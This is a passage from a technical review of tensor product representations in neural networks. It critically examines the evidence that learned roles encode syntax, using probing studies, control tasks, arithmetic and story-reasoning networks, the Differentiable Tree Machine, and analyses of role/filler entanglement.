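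| Dataset | Plain Transformer | Continuous roles | Role dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news, one-sentence summaries) | 34.5 / 13.0 | 32.0 / 11.3 | 35.8 / 14.1 |
| Wikihow (instructions) | 35.9 / 13.5 | 30.1 / 8.5 | 36.7 / 13.8 |
| Scientific papers | 38.0 / 11.3 | 34.7 / 8.5 | 38.4 / 11.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 41.2 / 18.7 | 40.7 / 18.2 | 41.0 / 18.4 |

The dictionary network leads on three datasets, by about a point on XSum and by less on the other two, and trails slightly on the fourth. It has about 6% more parameters than the plain Transformer, but size alone probably doesn't explain its lead, because the network with continuous roles is larger still and comes last on every dataset.

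Jiang and colleagues attribute the lead to the roles, arguing that readable syntax gives the decoder better control over sentence structure. If so, people should notice better grammar. Three judges compared 120 pairs of XSum summaries. The majority preferred the dictionary network's grammar in 47 pairs and the plain Transformer's in 39, with no winner in the other 34. The researchers call the difference significant, but 86 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly almost half the time. On Wikihow, the grammar votes were 48 to 45. The judges preferred the dictionary network's Wikihow summaries overall, by 59 to 43, so they mostly liked something other than the grammar.

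### Four probing tasks

A probe on an encoder usually predicts a property of the word at its own position. A decoder hasn't written that word yet, so these probes used the vectors at each position to predict properties of the word about to appear there. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe chose among labels such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In dependency labelling, it received the vectors for a word and for the word it attaches to, and predicted the relation between them, such as subject and verb. In semantic role labelling, it received the vectors for a verb and a phrase and predicted the phrase's role, such as the one who pushes or the one who gets pushed. In named entity labelling, it predicted whether a name belongs to a person, a place, an organisation or something else.

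No hand-labelled data existed for this purpose, so the researchers labelled the summaries with standard software, which for three of the tasks was Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit. They trained the probes on human-written summaries and tested them on summaries that the networks had written. The test text therefore differed between networks, and a difference of a point or so between their scores may mean only that one network writes sentences that are easier to label.

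These are the F1 scores for the last decoder layer of the networks trained on XSum:

| Task | Roles | Fillers | Bound output | Plain Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Dependency | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Semantic role | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Named entity | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the roles encode "a wealth of syntactic structures" and that the fillers encode more of the meaning. Their best evidence is the comparison between the first and last rows. The bound output scores about the same on parts of speech and named entities, while the roles score 14 points higher on parts of speech than on named entities. In the first layer this gap is only about 3 points, and it tends to grow with depth. Compared with the fillers, the roles have lost more information about entity types than about grammar.

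The other half of the conclusion has less support. Probes score higher on the fillers than on the roles in every task, including the three meant to be captured by the roles. The gap is 26 points on dependencies, so the filler predicts the grammatical relation of the next word much better than the role vector does.

The researchers also say that the fillers do worse than the plain Transformer on parts of speech because the roles encode some of that information. But the fillers do worse only in the first three layers. In layer 2 they score 63.5 against the Transformer's 65.4, and from layer 4 on they are level or ahead. Their largest advantage is on named entities, where they score 76.3 against 72.3 in layer 5. The paper's claim that the bound output makes syntax more interpretable at every layer doesn't quite hold either, since the plain Transformer scores higher on parts of speech in the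 first two layers and on dependencies in the second.

### A role can't contain more than its filler

The fillers' lead over the roles follows partly from the formula for R. Once training has fixed W and r, the role depends on the filler and on nothing else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply a standard theorem to cases like this, the data-processing inequality. If T is the label, F a vector and c any function of it, then

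I(T; F) ≥ I(T; c(F))

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing a vector can throw information away but can't add any. The role is one such function of the filler, and so is the bound output.

Because the roles are computed from the fillers, any grammatical information in the roles is also in the fillers. The bound output's lead of 0.6 points over the fillers on parts of speech must therefore be noise or a difference in how easily a probe can extract the information. If the roles were computed from something else, each could hold information the other lacks, but in this design only the fillers can.

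The roles could still be useful as a filter that keeps grammar and discards most other information, and the low entity score is some evidence for that. But an untrained filter might also keep a fair amount of grammar. One could test this by keeping the trained fillers, computing roles from them with random values for W and r, and training the same probes on those roles. If the random roles scored close to 56 on parts of speech, most of the apparent grammar would come from the fillers, and the trained dictionary would contribute little.

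Jiang and colleagues do not report such a baseline. They also do not report the score from always guessing the most common label or from probes trained on random vectors.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also score highly by memorising that "the" is a determiner and "ran" a verb, as long as the vectors let it recognise the words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real ones. "Cat" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

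They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before the Transformer era, using 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the vector's numbers, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could learn nearly any labelling of the words. Limiting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

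The type of probe therefore matters for the role scores, but in the summarisation paper Jiang and colleagues describe a two-layer network on top of the vectors in the main text and a linear layer in the appendix. If the main text is right, the probes are of the kind that Hewitt and Liang found least selective. A linear probe on an untrained version of ELMo's recurrent layers also reached 96.3% on parts of speech, less than a point below its score on the trained layers, so a random-role baseline would be informative here.

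Selectivity also complicates comparisons between vectors. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. Fillers may likewise make the word easier to identify than roles do. The decoder has to choose a next word, so a late filler should come close to specifying it, and the word alone often reveals the part of speech, as in the tagging experiment. Part of the fillers' 18-point lead may therefore come from word identity, in which case the raw scores overstate how much better fillers encode grammar than roles do. A control task would help test this.

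A control task on role vectors would check the probe and also give direct evidence on whether roles and fillers are entangled. The random labels depend only on which word comes next, so a probe that learned them from the roles would have to be using word identity, which the fillers are supposed to carry.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of how much information a vector contains. They therefore reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising, and they see no difference between learning the task and finding the structure. They also argue that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe could only teach us about language. They conclude that researchers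 should ask how easy the information is to extract, though in 2020 they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction precisely.

*Ease of extraction* is also the only way the role dictionary could help. A linear probe measures it roughly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that follow a simple rule take fewer bits than labels that have to be memorised word by word.

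Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also cast doubt on part-of-speech tagging as a test of sentence structure. They compared the language model BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the labels. For dependency relations, which depend more on context, the English gain was 12.2%, the largest of any language. A part-of-speech score can therefore be high because a vector identifies the word, and dependency labelling is the better test. The roles' dependency score peaks at 66.7 in layer 3 and falls to 60.8 by layer 6, while the fillers' score stays above 86 from layer 3 on.

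Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting, and it scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the representation can contain the information needed for the control task even though the labels are random, so a control score reflects the vectors as well as the probe.

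Researchers have kept the idea and refined it. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states lead to the right answer when copied into another run of a language model. Copying works more often for states early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

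The equivalent for role vectors would be to shuffle the labels among occurrences of the same word, for instance by randomly reassigning the noun and verb labels of "surf". A probe that only recognised "surf" would do equally well on shuffled and real labels, so any advantage on the real labels would have to come from the context.

### Comparing scores across tasks

The evidence that roles favour syntax rests on comparing scores from tasks that differ in difficulty and number of labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that probes of this kind can't show how much different features contribute to a representation, and that correlations between features make this harder. It proposes predicting the representation from the features instead. Here, that would mean reconstructing the role vectors from part of speech, entity type and the word itself, and seeing which helps most.

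*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests placing a score between a floor that information already at hand would reach and a ceiling that the full input would allow. A rough version, with guessing as the floor and the fillers' score as the ceiling, could change which task the roles do better on. By raw score, they get 91% of the fillers' result on semantic roles and only 76% on parts of speech. If always guessing the most common label scored 60 on semantic roles and 15 on parts of speech, the roles would cover 61% of the distance between guessing and the fillers on semantic roles and 70% on parts of speech. These floors are invented, since the real ones are missing, but a high floor for semantic roles is plausible. The roles' score on that task stays between 71.8 and 73.8 in all six layers, which suggests that something simple accounts for most of it.

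To find out what one vector adds to another, *Conditional probing* (2021) trains two probes. Both receive a baseline vector, but one also receives the vector under study while the other receives zeros in its place. With the filler as the baseline, the role can only make information easier for the probe to use, for the reason given above. With the role as the baseline, the experiment would measure how much grammatical information the filler adds. If grammar were cleanly separated into the role, the filler would add almost no grammatical information, which the scores in the table make very unlikely.

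A vector can contain information that a linear probe cannot decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear ones. The distinction matters here because the network assembles each role vector from eight nearly discrete choices. If entry 4 in one head meant "person's name" only when another head had picked entry 17, a linear probe couldn't use the combination. The roles' score of 42.2 on named entities is therefore a lower limit on the information about named entities that they contain.

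Even a reliable linear probe would be weak evidence that building roles in helps. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that if a network's hidden state has the form of a TPR, a linear probe amounts to an unbinding operation. They fitted TPRs to small recurrent networks and to language models such as Qwen3-8B, none of which has explicit roles. Probes whose weights they computed from the fitted roles and fillers performed about as well as trained ones. The inputs were simple (sequences of six numbers and sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef"), but the result fits the table above, where the plain Transformer, which has no role dictionary, comes within 1.2 points of the bound output on every task.

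An analyst also can't tell from a probe's accuracy where to intervene. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted the failures of medical language models into three types. Directions taken from trained probes and directions found by contrasting the models' activations were about equally accurate, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but they pointed different ways. Someone editing the models could not have used accuracy to choose between them.

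### Roles and the parts people play in events

*Emergent Semantic Proto-role Structure in Tensor Product Representations*, an unpublished student report by Singh and Smolensky, tested a similar network against human annotations instead of software labels. Linguists also use the word "role" for the part a noun plays in an event. In "Devanshu hit the baseball with his bat", Devanshu is the agent, the baseball the patient and the bat the instrument. Linguists can't agree on a full list of these semantic roles, so David Dowty proposed in 1991 to describe each noun by a set of properties. The report's dataset has 1,960 sentences annotated with 14 of these properties, such as whether the participant chose to be involved or changed location.

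Singh and Smolensky trained a small network, with three layers, three heads and 50 roles, to fill in missing words in web text. They sorted the human annotations into eight clusters and labeled six of them with meanings such as agent, instrument or location. They then trained a linear probe to predict a noun's 14 properties from its role vector in the last layer, and counted how often the prediction fell into the right cluster.

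The probe on the best of the three heads was right 24.5% of the time, and the probes on the others were right 17.7% and 14.5% of the time. Guessing at random among the eight clusters would give 12.5%, but the report doesn't include the cluster sizes. If the largest cluster held a quarter of the nouns, always guessing it would beat every head. Joining the vectors of all three heads gave 22.0%, less than the best head alone. The joined vector contains everything in the best head's vector, so either the probe overfitted or the scores are too noisy for a difference of a few points to mean much.

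The researchers also looked at which role had the largest weight for each noun in the best head. Role 10 went with the agent cluster and role 32 with locations, and they present only these two as clear. They offer some interpretation of five more, though they describe role 15 only as marking the opposite of an agent. Of the 50 roles, they list 14 as ones they could not interpret and don't comment on another 29.

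Role 10 goes with agents and is slightly negative for the cluster of living patients, which suggests that it distinguishes acting from being acted on. Without that negative value, role 10 might simply mark words for people, since agents tend to be people. The evidence for role 32, the other clear case, is weaker. The researchers recognised the location cluster by the words in it, so a role that marked place words would fit it just as well. Role 35 seems to mark living things in general. Being alive is part of a noun's meaning wherever it stands in the sentence, so by design it should have been in the filler.

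## Roles as variables in mathematics, programs and stories

Linguists disagree about which grammatical roles exist, so a label like "agent" is hard to check. The structure of arithmetic, computer programs and simple invented stories is known exactly, and several groups built explicit-binding networks for them. They claimed that a role not only collects similar items but works like a variable in algebra, a slot that can hold any value and that a rule treats the same way regardless of the value. For example, the rule for a/b is the same whether the denominator is 4 or 7,000, and 4 could also be the numerator.

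A property shared by the items in a role is enough to support a category label. A variable label also implies that the network can handle fillers and structures that never occurred together in training, so tests on new combinations matter more here than they did for grammar.

### Numerators and denominators

Schlag and colleagues trained the TP-Transformer on 120 million short problems from the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 question categories. The network reads a problem one character at a time. At each position, an attention head computes a continuous role and binds it to a filler, which is the weighted average of the information the head gathers from other positions.

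The role therefore comes from the position that retrieves information, and the filler comes from the positions it retrieves from. If the 4 in 12/4 attends to the slash, the filler describes the slash, not the 4, and the role should mean something like "second argument of". This differs from the textbook representation of a fraction, where the numerator and denominator are fillers bound to two roles.

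To interpret the roles, Schlag and colleagues looked at which characters fell into each of 20 clusters of one head's role vectors. Cluster 9 contained the ones digits of factors in a numerator, and cluster 6 those of factors in a denominator. The most informative cases are fractions of fractions, such as (12/3)/(8/4), which equals (12 × 4)/(3 × 8) because dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by its inverse. The 4 comes after a slash, as the 3 does, but it belongs in the numerator of the simplified fraction. In three of the problems the paper displays, the network gives a number in this position the numerator role, whereas a cluster for digits after a slash would have grouped it with the 3.

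The researchers picked the head at random rather than searching for the most readable one. But they found the labels by inspection, displayed only problems that the network had solved correctly, and didn't count how many numerator digits fell outside cluster 9. The network had not seen the 128 test problems in training, but the researchers chose the labels and judged their fit on the same problems. They also write that the network has "learned and used" the distinction between numerator and denominator. The clusters are evidence that it learned the distinction, but to show that the network uses it, they would have had to change a role and see whether the answer changed.

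Schlag and colleagues also examined the attention weights of one head on three problems. Digits in a denominator attended to the slash, and in one problem the head skipped −297, which was in a numerator between two denominators. They interpret this as the relation "second argument of". However, this analysis doesn't involve the role vectors, only attention weights, which every Transformer has. They say that the maps give better insights than before, but they don't show the ordinary Transformer's maps for comparison.

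### Why a network might need these roles

Schlag and colleagues also argue that ordinary attention can confuse (a/b)/(c/d) with (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose that in one layer the position of a retrieves information from b, and the position of c retrieves information from d. In the next layer, another position averages the results at a and c. Apart from a constant factor, it receives

a + c + g(b) + g(d)

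where g stands for matrices that are the same at every position. Swapping b and d leaves this sum unchanged, so the two expressions look identical. With roles, the sum becomes

a + c + g(b, r₁) + g(d, r₂)

where r₁ is the role computed at a and r₂ the role computed at c. Swapping b and d now generally changes the result.

The argument applies to a simplified network with one head and no other processing between the attention layers. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a full Transformer may resolve the ambiguity with its other heads or non-linear layers. The argument also works for any two different vectors r₁ and r₂, whether or not they mean anything to a mathematician.

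If the roles worked as variables, they should help most on problems with larger numbers or more terms than the training problems, because a rule stated with variables holds for any value. On new problems of familiar kinds, the TP-Transformer answered 81.9% correctly and an ordinary Transformer 79.5%. On the extrapolation problems, the TP-Transformer scored 54.7% and the ordinary Transformer 53.3%. A TP-Transformer with slightly fewer parameters than the ordinary network scored 52.0%, and an even smaller one scored 54.7%, so differences this small are hard to attribute to the roles.

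### Partial results with and without roles

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, analysed trained copies of both networks to find out whether the networks evaluate an expression piece by piece. In (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, for example, a network might first compute the sum and store it at the plus sign. If so, the vectors at the plus sign should be closer together for two problems whose sums are 5 and 6 than for two whose sums are 5 and 12.

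They wrote roughly 200 problems with single-digit numbers for each of six expressions, and correlated the distances between vectors with the differences between partial results. Over all operators, the rank correlation was 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the ordinary Transformer. When they paired each operator with the result of a different operator in the same problem, the correlations fell to 0.122 and 0.167. Each network has the higher correlation on nine of the 18 operators they list separately.

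Both networks therefore seem to store partial results in sensible places, so explicit roles don't seem necessary for this. The comparison isn't quite even, because the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the ordinary network for 700,000. The correlations also don't follow accuracy closely. On x₁ + x₂ × x₃, the ordinary network had a higher correlation at the multiplication sign than the TP-Transformer (0.251 against 0.132), but got only 38% of the answers right, against 92%.

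The published figures show query vectors, which determine where a head attends. Russin and colleagues say that the role vectors gave qualitatively similar results. If so, the role at a plus sign varies with the value of the sum, which is content that the design assigns to the filler.

### People and places in short stories

The bAbI tasks are 20 kinds of question about short artificial stories. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) used them to illustrate how to carry out logical inference with TPRs. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) built a network that learns the vectors from the stories and answers alone.

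Its memory is a three-dimensional block of numbers, and each fact in it binds an entity, a relation and another entity. "Mary went to the kitchen" could become

Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen

The first two vectors together act as the role, "where Mary is", and the third is the filler. To answer "Where is Mary?", the network unbinds with its vectors for Mary and for the relation. If Mary then goes to the garden, the network retrieves the old location, subtracts that binding from the memory and adds the new one, much as a program overwrites a variable. The network's design also includes a "move" operation, which stores the old filler under a second relation, and a "backlink", which stores the fact with the two entities reversed.

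The designers fixed the algebra, but the network has to learn which vectors to use. Schlag and Schmidhuber examined what a network had learned from stories in which people change rooms and pick up and put down objects. They computed its entity and relation vectors for every distinct sentence in the validation stories, measured the cosine similarity between each pair of sentences, and grouped similar sentences.

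The vectors for the first entity formed four clusters almost at right angles to each other, one for each of the four people, regardless of what else the sentence contained. The first relation vectors formed three less distinct clusters, for moving, picking something up and putting something down. For the second entity, kitchen and bathroom shared one cluster, and garden and hallway shared another. Yet networks trained on this task got fewer than 2% of the questions wrong on average, so they must have distinguished the kitchen from the bathroom somewhere, perhaps in another vector or in small differences within the cluster, which are harder to see in a similarity matrix.

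As in the mathematics study, the labels came from inspecting the clusters. But Schlag and Schmidhuber also tested the network on new combinations of characters and tasks. They merged eight tasks and added five new characters, training the network on stories about Alex from all eight tasks, Glenn from six, Jordan from four, Mike from two and Logan from one. They then tested the network on every character in every task. It was highly accurate even on pairings it had not trained on, so what it learned about one person's movements carried over to others, as one would expect if the person were a variable. This is better evidence than the clusters, though it doesn't show that each cluster does what its label suggests.

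Another experiment gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting the relations. The network still solved 12 of the 20 tasks after its move and backlink operations were removed. This surprised the researchers, because some of those tasks seemed to need more steps. They concluded that the network had learned representations that got around the limits of the architecture. In such a network, a vector in the place for "is-at" may represent something more complicated than a location.

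### From word problems to programs

*Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes TP-N2F, a network that converts a question into a program that solves it. In one example, the problem is to find the number that leaves 88 when 20 is subtracted from 60 percent of it. The program adds 20 and 88, divides 60 by 100, and divides the first result by the second to get 180.

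The encoder, which reads the question, follows the design of Palangi and colleagues, with 150 fillers and 50 roles. The decoder, which writes the program, treats each step as a TPR of the form

H = a₁ ⊗ o ⊗ p₁ + a₂ ⊗ o ⊗ p₂

where o is the operation, a₁ and a₂ are its arguments, and p₁ and p₂ are the first and second argument positions. It retrieves an argument by unbinding first the position and then the operation.

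The position roles need no interpretation, because training compares what the network retrieves for p₁ with the correct first argument. The encoder's 50 roles have no such target, so Chen and colleagues interpreted them by looking at selected questions and ignoring weights below 0.1. They report that role 12 marks the words for what the program should compute and role 3 marks the words for the information given. They don't report purity or coverage for either role, or label the other 48.

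Neither role 3 nor role 12 behaves like a variable. If all four words of "given a number *a*" get role 3, the sum of the bindings contains (given + a + number + *a*) ⊗ role 3, and unbinding role 3 would return a blend of four words instead of one value. The network never performs this step, since the decoder's unbinding vectors are unrelated to the encoder's roles. Roles 3 and 12 are better described as categories for parts of a question. The fillers seem to mark the same parts, since "consider" and "you are given" share filler 146, and "what is" and "find" share filler 120.

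The researchers also examined the decoder's unbinding vectors for operations. They reduced the vectors' dimensions with principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors differ most, and sorted the averages into three, four, five and six clusters. With five clusters on one dataset, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division shared a cluster, as did operations for squares and volumes. With four clusters on another dataset, functions for processing strings shared a cluster. Chen and colleagues point out that the network received no information about what the operations mean. But training did supply the correct operation at every step. As in the question-answering study, the researchers also don't report clusters from the LSTM baseline.

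Chen and colleagues prove that if the decoder retrieves the right fillers, H must be a TPR plus a remainder that unbinding cannot detect. For example, if H has rows (1, 3, 9) and (2, 1, −5), unbinding with (1, 0, 0) returns (1, 2), the vector for cats, and unbinding with (0, 1, 0) returns (3, 1), the vector for dogs. The third column doesn't affect either result. The same reasoning works for every matrix, since whatever unbinding returns can be called the fillers. So the proof shows that a decoder with correct outputs is consistent with the TPR description, but not how the network arrived at H.

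An explicit-binding network outperformed an ordinary LSTM network on a cleaned-up test set of programming questions. The LSTM encoder and decoder produced a program that passed all the tests 76.8% of the time. Replacing only the encoder with an explicit-binding one raised this to 77.7%, replacing only the decoder raised it to 84.4%, and replacing both raised it to 93.5%. Enlarging the LSTM network to a similar number of parameters made it worse, so size doesn't explain the gain. The explicit-binding decoder, whose argument roles have a fixed meaning, helped much more on its own than the encoder, whose roles the researchers had to interpret.

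### Roles that mean something before training

In Soulos and colleagues' Differentiable Tree Machine, every role is by design a position in a tree. The machine has three operations from the programming language Lisp. *Car* extracts the left subtree, *cdr* extracts the right subtree, and *cons* joins two trees under a new root, which can carry a new word. At each step, a small Transformer called the agent computes weights for the three operations and for all the trees produced so far. The machine adds up the weighted results and stores the sum as a new tree. The last tree is the output.

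A vector represents "left child" because the matrix for car moves whatever fills that role to the root and moves everything below it up one level, not just because a designer gives it that name. To test how much this matters, Soulos and colleagues kept the roles but let training find the matrices. The network still scored 99% on new sentences of familiar shapes and on sentences with new adjectives. But on sentences with longer strings of adjectives, and so deeper trees, accuracy fell from 100% to 35%. Training didn't constrain how the matrices handled positions it had left empty. Roles become tree positions because the operations apply the same rule to every position, including unused ones.

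With the designers' matrices, the tree machine scored 100% on both kinds of new sentence in three of four tasks. An ordinary Transformer and an LSTM scored 0%, and none of the other networks scored above 19%. These figures exclude runs of the tree machine that failed to reach 90% accuracy in training.

### Reading a sequence of operations

Since the roles have a known meaning, the analyst only has to interpret the agent's choices. By the end of training, nearly all the weight at each step falls on one operation and one tree per argument, so the steps read like a program.

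One task is to turn a logical form into a passive sentence, which requires adding "was" and "by". None of the three operations seems able to add a word to a tree on its own. Soulos and colleagues found that the trained network first took the cdr of a tree with only one child, which gives an empty tree. It then used cons to build a tree with the new word as the root and the empty tree as both children.

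The following sequence, written by hand as an illustration, uses the same method. Its input has "kissed" in the left branch and the noun phrases "my blue giraffe" and "a fox" in the right branch. The names in capitals are the dataset's labels for the nodes.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car of the input | V, with "kissed" below it |
| 2 | cdr of 1 | Empty tree |
| 3 | cons of 2 and 2, root "was" | "was" |
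| 4 | cons of 3 and 2, root AUXPS | "was", with its label |
| 5 | cons of 2 and 2, root "by" | "by" |
| 6 | cons of 5 and 2, root PPS | "by", with its label |
| 7 | cdr of the input | Both noun phrases |
| 8 | car of 7 | "my blue giraffe" |
| 9 | cdr of 7 | "a fox" |
| 10 | cons of 6 and 8, root PPPS | "by my blue giraffe" |
| 11 | cons of 1 and 10, root VPPS | "kissed by my blue giraffe" |
| 12 | cons of 4 and 11, root VP | "was kissed by my blue giraffe" |
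| 13 | cons of 9 and 12, root S | "a fox was kissed by my blue giraffe" |

Such a sequence is easiest to read backwards. Step 13 joined trees 9 and 12, step 12 joined trees 4 and 11, and so on until every branch reaches the input or a newly written word. This also shows which steps contributed to the result. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) explains that the machine runs for a preset number of steps, between 12 and 28, so a trace may contain trees that no later step uses.

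If each choice is all-or-nothing, the trace shows exactly how the output was computed, and anyone can check it by carrying out the steps. The clusters in the other networks don't provide a record like this. But the trace covers only one input, and it doesn't explain why the agent chose cdr at step 2. The agent is a Transformer with unlabelled vectors, so finding the general rule behind its choices is an ordinary interpretability problem.

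The machine's choices are also slightly mixed. It relies on mixtures of operations and trees while it learns, and when Soulos and colleagues forced it to make discrete choices during training, it scored between 0% and 9% even on the training data. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the weight of an operation never falls to zero. The small remainders add up over several steps. If the chosen operation had a weight of 0.98 each time, "my blue giraffe" would keep 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of its strength after the six operations in the table. The rest of the output would come from operations that the trace leaves out.

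The 2024 version stores only the filled positions of a tree, numbering the root 1, its left child 2 and its right child 3. To take the left subtree, the machine keeps the even-numbered positions and halves their numbers. It also accepts plain sequences, starting with each word as a separate one-node tree and combining them using only cons. If the output is also a sequence and no parser is available to turn it into a tree, the designers place its words from left to right at the bottom of a tree, all at the same depth. The roles then still have meanings fixed in advance, but they specify only each word's place in the sequence.

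## Whether role and filler stay separate

The tree machine's designers fixed its role vectors in advance and made them orthogonal. The vector for "left child" is the same whatever word fills it, and unbinding that role returns exactly the stored word. Learned roles are not guaranteed to have either property, but a label such as "subject" depends on both. The role vector has to mean "subject" whichever noun fills it, and unbinding it has to return that noun instead of a mixture.

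### Three kinds of entanglement

Role and filler can become entangled in three ways. One is *content in the role*, where the role vector changes with the word bound to it. For example, a network might use (1, 0) for the subject role when the subject is "cats" and (0.8, 0.6) when it is "dogs".

*Structure in the filler* is the reverse. In the earlier "Who is chasing?" example, the filler for cats had a third number for the word's place in the sentence. Real networks probably put structure in their fillers too, since the summarisation network's fillers predict grammar better than its roles do.

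*Crosstalk* is the leakage between overlapping roles that Smolensky called intrusion. It can occur even when no role depends on a word and no filler depends on a position. For example, let r₁ and r₂ be role vectors of length one with an inner product of 0.3. Unbinding T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ with r₁ itself gives

T r₁ = (r₁ · r₁) f₁ + (r₂ · r₁) f₂ = f₁ + 0.3 f₂

If f₁ is cats, (1, 2), and f₂ is dogs, (3, 1), the result is (1.9, 2.3). This is still closer to cats than to dogs, so a network that picks the nearest word would answer correctly. But crosstalk grows with the number of items. With ten items whose roles have pairwise inner products of 0.3, unbinding one role returns its filler plus 0.3 times each of the other nine fillers, which together have 2.7 times the weight of the right one.

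### What better unbinding vectors can repair

As with the subject and object roles at the start, a separate unbinding vector for each role removes crosstalk. Here the vector for the first role is

u₁ = (r₁ − 0.3 r₂) / 0.91

and T u₁ = f₁ exactly. For any number of linearly independent roles, Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, obtain the unbinding vectors from the left inverse of the matrix whose columns are the role vectors.

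The repair requires knowing every role in the sum, because each unbinding vector must cancel all the other roles. It also fails if the roles are linearly dependent, and it can amplify errors if they are nearly parallel. For two roles with inner product c, the unbinding vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.05 when c is 0.3 but 7.1 when c is 0.99. At 0.99, a small error in the stored matrix could grow about sevenfold.

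Unbinding vectors return whatever the network bound, so they can't remove structure from a filler. In the "Who is chasing?" network, perfect unbinding would return the position number along with the word.

Content in the role makes the fillers harder still to recover. Suppose the object role is always (0, 1), and the subject role is (1, 0) for cats and (0.8, 0.6) for dogs, as above. In "cats chase dogs" the two roles are at right angles, so (0, 1) unbinds the object correctly. In "dogs chase cats" the same vector returns cats + 0.6 × dogs, or (2.8, 2.6), which is closer to dogs than to cats. The vector (−0.75, 1) would unbind the object correctly here, but finding it requires already knowing that the subject is dogs.

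### Failures on new combinations

The networks in the previous sections usually produce the unbinding vector from the question or the current word. None of them computes a matrix inverse, so training has to make the vector match the right role. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2024) lists three conditions for this to work: the roles must be linearly independent, each unbinding vector must correlate strongly with its role, and the fillers must contain the information the task needs.

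They tested these conditions with a memory task. The network reads a series of word pairs (x, y), then gets each x alone and has to return the y that came with it. The obvious solution is to make x the role and y the filler. The hardest version uses four sets of 250 arbitrary words, X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂. During training, words from X₁ are paired only with words from Y₁, and words from X₂ only with words from Y₂. In the test, words from X₁ are paired with words from Y₂.

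This split reveals when a role vector carries information about the filler. During training, a word from X₁ never appears with a word from Y₂, so a role vector that also depends on which set y came from causes no errors. At test time, the network computes the role from x and an unfamiliar kind of y, but it computes the unbinding vector from x alone, so the two may no longer match.

The test used Fast Weight Memory, a successor to Schlag and Schmidhuber's story-reading network. Fast Weight Memory binds two role vectors and a filler at each word. It recalled 44.9% of the new combinations on average, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points across ten training runs, so some runs did much better than others.

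Park and colleagues also compared the vectors directly, in a somewhat easier version of the task. They held y fixed, varied x, and found that the roles for different words were not orthogonal. This could mean that each role contained some information about the shared y, or that the network distinguished the x words poorly. The unbinding vector resembled the role only weakly, even for the same x.

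This led to a wrong answer in a story task. Julie moves to the office and then to the kitchen, and the network has to identify her location. The name Julie had appeared in training, but not in this kind of story. The role vectors of the two sentences about Julie were less similar than those for a familiar name, and the question's unbinding vector did not match them, so the network answered "office".

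### Two remedies

Park, Choi and Lee's remedy is a module that can replace the part of a network that produces roles, fillers and unbinding vectors. It starts with a rough version of each vector and divides the input into several parts. For each part, it distributes a total weight of 1 among the vectors, so if most of the weight goes to the filler, little is left for the roles. It then updates each vector with a weighted average of the parts and repeats the process two or three times.

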